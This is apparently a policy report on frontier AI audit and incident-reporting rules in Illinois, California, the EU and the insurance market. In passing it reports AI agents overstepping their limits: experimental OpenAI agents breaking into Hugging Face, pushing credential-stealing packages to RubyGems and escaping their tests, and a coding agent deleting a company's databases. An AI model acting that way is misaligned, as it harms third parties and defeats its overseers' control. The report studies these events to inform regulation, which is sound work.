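Customers can't now tell whether a missing audit report means that a developer refused an audit or that nobody asked for one. Illinois will publish a list of large developers that have filed the disclosure statements the Act requires, and from 2028 each of them will have to publish an audit report. A missing report will then look much more like a refusal. In the earlier model, this publicity could raise *s*, the cost of refusal, well beyond the fine, but only if customers care about catastrophic risk.

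### Eight days in May

SB 315 began in January 2025 as a set of technical changes to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. Legislators often file such placeholder bills and fill them in later. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first full text, *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), on 11 May 2026. Eight days later she filed a second amendment that rewrote the audit rules, and the final law kept the rewritten rules.

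| | Text of 11 May | Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| What the auditor reports | Any noncompliance it identifies | Whether the developer "substantially complied", and any material deviations |
| What the state can see | The report, with only the redactions federal law requires | The report, with the developer's permitted redactions |
| Independence | The word "independent" | No financial interest either way; the fee can't depend on the result |
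| Competence | Not mentioned | Demonstrated competence, including experience with frontier safety experts |
| Limits on the auditor | None stated | Developer may restrict copying and note-taking |
| What an equivalent federal law could replace | Incident reporting | The whole Act, if the federal law also requires equivalent audits |

Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that later amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI Project, Anthropic and the state's emergency agency. It did not identify who had asked for each change.

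Some of the changes improved the audit. The first text would have let a developer hire a firm in which it owned shares, as long as someone called the firm independent. Reporting only material deviations is also defensible, because a long list of trivial slips could hide a serious one. But it gives an auditor that wants to keep its client some room to decide what is trivial. The state's loss of access is harder to justify, because government agencies routinely handle trade secrets and the final Act shields audit reports from public records requests.

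The Illinois Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The first audits are more than a year away, and a federal law could override state audit rules before then.

### California recognises auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. The signed text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an independent verification organization. An applicant will have to show its qualifications and describe the tests and methods it proposes to use.

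The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, employs people with enough technical expertise, and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An IVO can accept reasonable market fees from those companies if the fees don't depend on its conclusions. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for example over a conflict of interest or a cybersecurity lapse.

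The agency will convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help write the standards. Including the engineers is sensible because they know how the systems work, but it also gives developers a part in writing the standards that others will use to judge them.

SB 813 expressly doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO or have an audit. By designating an auditor, the state would tell customers, insurers and courts that it considers the auditor competent. Developers would seek out a designated auditor only if one of those groups cared about the designation.

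AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors and requires them to register, although audits are voluntary for developers. The agency must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

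SB 813 defines a covered audit as an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems that are necessary for compliance with state law. An embedded evaluator such as METR mainly studies risk, so its work may fall outside that definition. But California already requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so an evaluator that checks whether Anthropic has done so might be conducting a covered audit without intending to.

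AB 1405 also became less strict before it was signed. An earlier version would have barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing anyone who had employed it in the previous 12 months. The signed version bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a client only during the audit. It replaces the rule on past employers with a general ban on relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair independence. An auditor could therefore start negotiating for a job with a client right after finishing a lenient report, unless the agency treated that as a breach of the general ban.

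### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

SB 813 was a very different bill when Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025. The attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025). These bodies would have set safety standards and certified AI models that met them. Certification would have given a developer a legal presumption in its favour in civil lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026).

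By January 2026, the bill had replaced these bodies with IVOs under a new state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The commission was still in the bill in July, when a covered audit could also mean an assessment against an "advanced safety standard", according to the California State Assembly's *SB 813*. This might have allowed IVOs to judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough, beyond what the law required. The signed text includes neither the commission nor the advanced standard.

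The signed text also omits the first version's presumption in favor of certified developers. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit carried out to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Suppose a fraud victim sues the developer of a model used in the fraud. Under the first version, the victim would have had to overcome the presumption if the developer was certified. Under the signed text, the developer can offer the audit as evidence of its care, and the victim can reply that the auditor never looked at fraud. Failing to meet one of the law's standards also doesn't by itself make a developer liable.

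Dropping the presumption gives developers less reason to volunteer for audits. In the earlier model, a legal shield would have increased *g*, the gain from a clean report, and so persuaded more developers to volunteer. But third parties harmed by certified models would have lost cases they might otherwise have won, perhaps because a certifier had been careless. California was probably right to drop the presumption, given how little anyone knows about which certifiers would be reliable.

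Illinois legislators also considered a liability shield. Senator Bill Cunningham's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Developers would not have needed an audit to qualify. Cunningham later co-sponsored SB 315, which leaves victims' existing rights to sue unchanged.

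### Virginia and New York

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* counts Virginia as the third state. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology to study how the state could license third-party AI auditors and to recommend legislation. If this goes to plan, lawmakers should have a licensing bill to consider in early 2027. For now, the law imposes no duties on developers or auditors.

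New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has no audit duty either. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Illinois requirement has no counterpart in New York or California law. When the New York bill's sponsors promoted it in early 2025, its main requirements included a yearly outside audit of each developer's safety plan, but the audit was dropped before the bill became law. The three states' laws otherwise share the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so the audit is the main thing Illinois added.

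### Who asked for these laws

State legislators proposed audits well before the Hugging Face breach. Representative Daniel Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025) would have required yearly outside audits in Illinois, and he later sponsored SB 315 in the House. SB 315 passed about six weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The breach may have helped the California bills through their final weeks, but both dated from February 2025.

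Politicians in both states presented their laws as a response to inaction in Washington. Pritzker said that many in Congress were "captive to special interests" that profit from an unregulated industry, according to the Daily Herald. Sen. Jerry McNerney said Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

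Advocacy groups did much of the detailed work on the bills. Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project complained that AI companies "grade their own homework". The Transparency Coalition offered input on the wording of the Illinois bill and testified for both California bills. The Senate committee's analysis lists Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the IVO model, as the source of SB 813, which in California means the group that proposed the bill.

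Auditing firms stand to gain from all three laws, most clearly from the Illinois law, which guarantees them customers. AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its rules if they meet certain conditions, since California's accountancy board already regulates them. That could make it easier for big accounting firms to enter the market than for small technical groups.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's main frontier safety law, in September 2025, but that law has no audit duty. Anthropic also raised concerns about SB 315, which later amendments addressed. This shows that the company was negotiating over the audit terms in May, which is not quite the same as asking for an audit. OpenAI has favoured similar laws in different states because together they could form a "de facto national framework", a phrase quoted in Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). That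 is an argument for consistency more than for audits, though it would help to explain why a developer might accept an audit duty in a familiar law.

Illinois also had less to lose than California. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all have their headquarters in California. In 2024, Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual audits. Illinois legislators could impose a duty on a dozen companies based elsewhere without much fear of losing jobs or tax revenue, and the Act makes those companies pay for administering it. California also had to consider its own budget. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) recorded an estimate that an earlier version of the auditor scheme would cost $5–10 million a year. The committee held the bill that August, and it did not become law until a year later.

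### Strong demand or cheap agreement?

Polls usually find large majorities in favour of AI safety rules. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed more than 2,000 British adults for Control AI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. It found that 87% would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release. The question didn't mention any drawbacks, and few people would tell a pollster they preferred unproven systems. A campaign group also has an interest in asking questions that produce a large majority.

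In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technological competition, asked about 3,100 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose keeping the rules, and 9% chose faster development. This is better evidence because the question included a trade-off, though slower development is a vague loss that most people would find hard to picture.

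Neither question was about compulsory independent audits. The polls cited by Brundage and colleagues come closer, since people in them preferred independent experts to companies or the government as testers. But someone can prefer independent testers without caring much whether any testing happens. A stronger test would be whether people would pay more for an audited chatbot, stop using an unaudited one, or vote against a legislator who opposed audits.

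The Illinois votes are consistent with broad but shallow public support. The 110–0 vote suggests that no House member expected to suffer for backing the bill, which was easy to support because its costs fell on a few companies in other states. In the same month, the state lost its right to see a nearly complete audit report. Few voters would have noticed that change, but a developer with trade secrets to protect had good reason to follow it closely. Public support of this kind can help pass an audit law, but it gives legislators little guidance on what the auditor should be able to see or publish.

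## European Union law: AI model evaluations, platform audits and dispute bodies

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to test them and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce those duties a year later. An older EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), makes the largest online platforms pay for yearly audits and lets people take complaints about the platforms to outside dispute bodies. Its record gives some idea of how such duties work once companies have had time to adjust.

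### When a model needs an outside evaluator

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. That is a tenth of the Illinois threshold, and the EU sets no minimum revenue.

The Act requires developers to evaluate these models but doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. That requirement comes from a voluntary code, which independent experts wrote to help developers comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that they comply.

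The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) says a developer must have both its own staff and qualified independent evaluators test a model before releasing it. The evaluators can't depend on the developer financially or be under its control, though the Code doesn't forbid the developer to pay them. They should get adequate access, including, where appropriate, access to the model's written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests that 20 working days is enough for most evaluations.

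A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must have already gone through the full risk assessment, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause serious harm.

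*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes this clause as pretty broad. It gives the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe, it may not need outside evaluations of the other two. That seems a sensible use of scarce evaluators, and the clause shouldn't exempt a model that is clearly more capable than any before it. But the developer runs the benchmarks and compares the models itself, and only has to justify the result to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

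A developer is also excused if it can't find a qualified evaluator. It has to start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 working days. If it finds nobody suitable, it can still release the model once its risk assessment accounts for the extra uncertainty. METR and the few other groups that do this work are already busy, so developers may need this exception fairly often. How easily they get it depends on how closely the AI Office checks their search.

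The developer must give the AI Office its full report on the model by the time of release, along with any available reports from the outside evaluators. The developer can redact only what national security laws require. Illinois will let developers redact much more from the audit reports it receives. In the EU, developers have to publish only a summary of their report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

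After release, the developer must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, again unless the model is similarly safe. The developer can't retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 working days. These terms would give SecureBio more freedom than it has in its current review, from which it needs Anthropic's permission to publish anything.

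All of this is evaluation rather than audit. The developer itself checks once a year whether it has followed its own safety framework, and the Code requires outside security reviews only where the developer lacks the expertise. Illinois roughly emphasizes audits over evaluations, so its auditors may notice carelessness inside a company that a European evaluator would normally have no reason to look for.

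### How quickly developers must report an incident

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. Each deadline runs from the day the developer learns that its model was directly or indirectly involved.

| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
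| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report describes the harm, the victims and the events that led to it. The developer must update it at least every four weeks and send a final report, including an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should slightly ease companies' legal concerns about sending one.

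OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so the Code would have given it until 25 July to report. That is two days longer than Illinois allows, though the breach might not count as an incident under Illinois law. OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, but it is less clear whether it had to.

### A definition written for something else

The AI Act's own definition of a serious incident covers everything in the table except the cybersecurity breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), explains why breaches are missing. The Act originally covered only AI systems, meaning products with a particular purpose, such as software that screens job applicants. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, legislators added rules for the general-purpose models inside such products. They required model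 developers to report serious incidents but kept the definition written for systems.

That definition fits a faulty product that injures someone much better than a model that breaks into another company's computers. Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, nobody was hurt, and LawAI sees no public evidence of a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. That leaves serious harm to property, but in rules about AI systems, "property" seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, OpenAI would not have had to report the incident.

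The Commission has tried to fix this through guidelines under which serious incidents also include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure. It isn't obvious whether this covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. LawAI argues that it does, partly because one of the guidelines' examples is a model copying itself out of secure storage, in which case the model is the attacker.

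LawAI's reading makes sense because the rule is meant to inform the regulator of dangers it can't see for itself. But neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court. A developer facing a large fine would surely argue that legislators chose the definition and that the Commission can't widen it through guidance. The Commission has also given less detailed help with models than with systems. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers only high-risk AI systems, though there is a reporting form for models, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025).

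Unreleased models are a further problem because the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind the Hugging Face breach. But it released GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a small part, on 9 July, while the agents were already misbehaving. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, and that OpenAI then had to report on the main model too. The case for a duty to report would have been much weaker if the incident had involved only unreleased models.

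OpenAI seems to have read its duties narrowly at least once. In May, its agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language, and some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI says OpenAI didn't report this to the AI Office. OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported the breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

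LawAI wants the Commission to state that attacks by models count as incidents, and to cover near misses that reveal a material increase in risk. It also suggests protecting companies that report from sanctions, as aviation does. For California, which is reviewing its own definition, LawAI recommends requiring developers to report a list of observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, even if no harm followed. This approach seems better for the EU too, because a developer can usually tell whether its model attacked someone, but could argue for months about whether the damage was serious.

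### What the Commission has done so far

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, obtain access to their models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its annual sales. For a company with €50 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

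The AI Office sent its first requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, including the use of outside evaluators. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate.

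On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' escapes. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She added that companies don't always know what their own agents are doing, and a reporting duty can't fix that without better monitoring.

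Virkkunen also said the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, which goes further than the Act's text. If the Commission enforces the Act that way, Meta would have to use outside evaluators even though it didn't sign the Code.

Bloomberg's sources expect formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic to open in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. The sources suggest that it could treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act exempts some research, however, which would give the companies a serious defence. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents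 at all. An investigation could also anger President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

### Yearly audits of online platforms

The AI Act's duties are too new to have much of a record, but the DSA has required outside audits for several years. Under Article 37, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its DSA duties, such as handling complaints properly and reducing the risks its service creates for society.

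The platform picks its auditor but has to give the auditor access to data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. The fee can't depend on the result, and nobody can audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. For a year before and after the audit, the auditor can't sell the platform other services related to the matters it examines. These rules are stricter than those in Illinois, and the limit on selling other services resembles a restriction that California dropped from AB 1405.

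Large accounting firms did much of the first round of audits, which the platforms published in late 2024. EY audited Google's and Meta's services, KPMG audited TikTok, and X, formerly Twitter, hired the consultancy FTI. Several platforms, including X, received negative opinions. Failing a single duty makes the overall opinion negative, so only the individual findings show whether a platform has one badly designed form or ignores most of the law.

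If an opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor recommends changes. The platform then has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't and what it will do instead. The Commission gets the complete report, and the public version leaves out confidential information. An auditor that couldn't examine something must explain why. In the first round, some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. They understandably wouldn't want the Commission to contradict them a few months later, but this left gaps in the areas that worried the regulator most.

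The audits don't seem to have led to the Commission's most important early case. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly because X's blue check marks misled users about which accounts it had verified. The Commission had opened that investigation in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports came out. It had its own staff and powers, so it didn't need auditors to identify what to investigate. A regulator with fewer specialists might depend on auditors more. Audits may still have prompted less visible fixes, and a company's audit history could matter in later cases.

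### From complaint to decision

Under Article 21 of the DSA, anyone in the EU who disagrees with a platform's decision about content or an account can challenge it before a private dispute body certified by a national regulator. This includes people who reported someone else's post that the platform then left up.

One such body, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It started with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) explains its procedure, which is free for users and begins with a short online form. Staff first check that the complaint is within the centre's scope and then ask the platform for the content. Specialists decide whether the platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account,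 and send their decision to both sides. This took 65 days on average.

In December 2025, for example, a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude. The photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules require. The Appeals Centre recommended restoring the photo for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026.

If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Appeals Centre can make a "default decision" in the user's favour. Courts can also rule against a defendant who doesn't turn up, which usually gives defendants a good reason to appear. But the Appeals Centre's decisions aren't binding. The DSA requires platforms to engage in good faith but lets them reject the result.

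From April 2025 to March 2026, the Appeals Centre received more than 24,000 complaints, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It made 10,285 decisions:

- In 7,378 (72%), the platform sent no content and the user won by default.
- In 1,714 (17%), the centre reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform.
- In 1,193 (12%), it reviewed the content and agreed with the platform.

The centre therefore disagreed with platforms in 59% of the cases it could review: 63% where the platform had left something up and 52% where it had removed something. People are more likely to complain about decisions that look wrong, so this doesn't mean that platforms get most of their decisions wrong. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2025), which covered its first ten months, said that more than three-quarters of its decisions had gone against the platform, but that count included default decisions. With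 those included, the figure for the later period is 88%. The increase may mean only that platforms answered less often.

The default decisions did little for people who had lost their accounts, because a user could win and still be locked out. More than 5,000 eligible complaints concerned suspensions, but platforms sent the relevant content in fewer than 150 cases that the centre decided. Sometimes they said they couldn't find it, or sent only the user's profile text, which was little help.

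Privacy concerns can be an obstacle to resolving disputes. YouTube sent the centre no content in the first period, so the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible complaints about the platform. YouTube said the centre lacked the safeguards needed for YouTube to share user data, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The two later signed a data-sharing agreement, which solved at least part of the problem, and YouTube began sending content. The centre has since reviewed more than 200 of YouTube's decisions to leave content up and disagreed with 53% of them.

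Platforms don't consistently tell the centre whether they have carried out its decisions. The best evidence comes from complaints by three groups that campaign against hate speech in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium. The centre reviewed more than 1,000 of their complaints about posts that platforms had left up, and agreed with the groups in 68% of them. It knows of only a handful of cases in which a platform then followed its recommendation.

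Platforms also pay little when they lose. The Appeals Centre said when it opened that it would charge them €95 a case. At that rate, a year of decisions would have cost all the platforms together less than €1 million. The DSA counts carrying out these decisions as one way for a large platform to reduce the risks it creates, so the Commission could treat constant refusal as evidence against a company. Until it does, a platform loses very little by ignoring the decisions.

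### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Meta created the Board, which began taking cases in 2020, and pays for it through a trust. Meta has promised to follow the Board's decisions on whether individual posts stay up or come down, unless doing so would break the law, but no statute requires it to. The promise does not cover the Board's recommendations on Meta's general policies, which Meta can decline as long as it responds publicly.

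Appealing to Meta's Oversight Board is free, but the Board chooses which cases to hear. It picks cases that raise wider questions, so one decision may affect many similar posts. By the end of 2021, it had received more than a million appeals and published 20 decisions, 14 of them against Meta. An ordinary user with a suspended account therefore had almost no chance of a hearing.

| | Appeals Centre Europe | Oversight Board |
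|---|---|---|
| Why the company takes part | The DSA requires it | Meta chose to |
| Who gets a decision | Almost anyone with an eligible complaint | People whose cases the Board selects |
| Cost to the complainant | None | None |
| If the company withholds evidence | The user wins by default | Meta has promised to cooperate |
| Must the company obey? | No | Yes, on individual posts |
| Decisions | 10,285 in a year | 20 by the end of 2021 |

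Meta could accept binding decisions partly because there would be so few of them. Obeying 20 rulings about posts is almost no burden for a company of its size, but 10,000 a year would take away much of its control over its own rules.

### What brought people in

The Appeals Centre received more complaints as it widened the range it accepted. It began taking complaints about Instagram in May 2025, and in June it added account suspensions, which quickly became its largest category. From July, it received more than 2,000 complaints almost every month. In March 2026, it received nine times as many eligible complaints as in April 2025, partly because some organisations file in bulk. By its latest report, it had received more than 30,000 complaints since opening, according to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*.

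Free filing probably also increased the number of disputes. Few people would pay much to contest a deleted photo, and even a small fee would add up for a group with hundreds of complaints. The number might have been higher if platforms had told users that dispute bodies exist, as the DSA requires. TikTok said in August 2025 that it expected to improve its notices by the end of the year, but didn't reply when the dispute bodies followed up in December.

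People kept bringing disputes even though platforms often ignored the decisions. Some presumably didn't know how little a decision might achieve. The campaign groups also brought cases to collect evidence of wider failures, and the Appeals Centre passed examples from those cases to the Commission for a report on systemic risks. A non-binding decision can therefore help an organisation that wants to influence a regulator, even when it is of almost no use to someone who wants an account back.

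The right to complain about other people's posts is the most relevant feature for AI. In 39% of eligible disputes, somebody wanted a platform to remove content that broke its rules. Some of them had been targets of abuse that other users might never notice. Under the AI Act, if somebody else's AI agents attack a company, the developer reports to the AI Office, which may investigate and impose a fine, but the victim has no dispute body to go to and no right under the Act to compensation.

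A dispute body for AI incidents would get far fewer cases than the Appeals Centre, but each would be harder to decide. A user can usually describe a deleted post and may have a copy, but someone harmed by an AI agent may not know which developer built the agent, and the developer holds most of the records. A right to complain would therefore need to come with a duty on developers to hand over those records. Letting complainants win by default when a developer withholds records would give developers a reason to comply only if the decision could cost them money, as it can in binding arbitration.

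## Insurers and business customers

Business customers and insurers could demand audits without waiting for a law. So far, customers have mostly asked for certificates about data security and management, and insurers have done more to exclude AI losses from coverage than to inspect AI developers.

### What customers ask for

Companies often ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report. An accounting firm examines the supplier's controls against criteria written by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report might help a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic find out whether the developer's former employees could still reach the customer's data. The accountants don't test whether the model would help someone write attack code.

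ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. To certify a company, an accredited body checks, for example, that it has assigned responsibilities and has a process for assessing risks. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. But the standard doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be, so two certified developers could accept very different levels of risk.

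AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, comes closer to testing the AI itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the insurer that helps fund AVERI, launched it in 2025. According to Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it has more than 50 controls. These cover dangers such as unauthorised actions and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. An outside auditor reviews the evidence every year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. ElevenLabs, an AI voice company, holds the certificate, which involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

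| Certificate | What the auditor examines | What a buyer still doesn't know about a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls that protect a service and its customers' data | What the model can do, and how the developer runs experiments outside that service |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's system for managing AI | Whether any particular model is safe enough |
| AIUC-1 | How a chosen agent behaves under attack, and the controls around it | How the developer's other agents and unreleased models behave |

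The agents that attacked Hugging Face were experimental and ran inside OpenAI's own tests. A buyer could have held all three certificates for an OpenAI product and learned little about those agents. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its systems to certify. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, model versions and tools the audit covered.

Few buyers seem to insist on anything closer to a frontier audit. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Nearly all of them must have signed up before Anthropic announced its embedded evaluators in October, so the lack of an embedded evaluator didn't stop them from buying, though some may have negotiated private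 checks.

### How an insurer can make refusal expensive

Liability insurance pays what a company owes to people it has harmed. Unlike most of a developer's customers, its insurer can therefore lose money when the developer harms a stranger. The insurer can respond to this risk through the policy's price, conditions or exclusions.

Suppose an insurer offers a developer $50 million of cover. It estimates a 1% chance of paying the full amount in a year if the developer has been audited, and a 3% chance if it hasn't. Its expected payout is $500,000 with an audit and $1.5 million without one, so it would charge an unaudited developer at least $1 million more. That is about the lowest price Brundage and colleagues give for a moderately thorough audit, so the saving might pay for one. But $1 million would matter little to a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. With $10 billion of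 cover and the same odds, refusing an audit would cost $200 million a year. In the earlier model, *s* therefore rises with the size of the policy.

An insurance policy's conditions can matter more than its price. An insurer could require a developer to isolate its experimental agents and let an inspector in after an incident. A developer that broke a condition might have to pay an entire claim itself. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurance could strengthen the White House Accord in a similar way. If a company reports a safety issue internally, he said, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny cover that protects executives from personal liability. This would encourage executives to fix problems, but also to avoid putting them in writing.

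An exclusion removes a type of loss from an insurance policy. A customer whose policy excludes AI losses, such as a hospital, may press the developer to accept responsibility for them. An exclusion strengthens the case for audits only if the insurer will restore the cover in return for a good audit report.

### Exclusions and small limits

Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policies for much of the American insurance industry, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability cover if they arise out of generative AI, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The definition, quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers any machine-based system "trained on data with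 the ability to create content or responses", so it applies whether or not a model has been audited.

Insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026, but few had used them, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. AIG, for example, told the Illinois regulator it had no plans to apply its exclusions, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, for policies that cover executives and professional mistakes, goes further than Verisk's and applies to almost any use or development of AI.

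In October, Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, told leading insurers that it would recommend clients look elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Marsh's clients want cover, which doesn't necessarily mean they want safer models. If another insurer covers them without asking about audits, they have no reason to press their AI suppliers for them.

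Cyber insurers have generally moved towards covering AI, but often with low limits. A client with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 for an AI claim, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). Policies also tend to be written for losses caused by intruders. A standard cyber policy might therefore not cover what happened in April, when a coding agent used valid credentials to delete the databases of PocketOS, a software company. A developer whose own agents escape from a test could have the same problem.

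Insurers have also begun to sell AI policies. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has a commercial interest in describing a shortage, but Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

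Brokers told the Journal that the biggest AI companies hold the usual general liability and cyber policies. General liability insurance normally covers injuries to other people and damage to their property, but the standard American form doesn't count electronic data as property, so it might not cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

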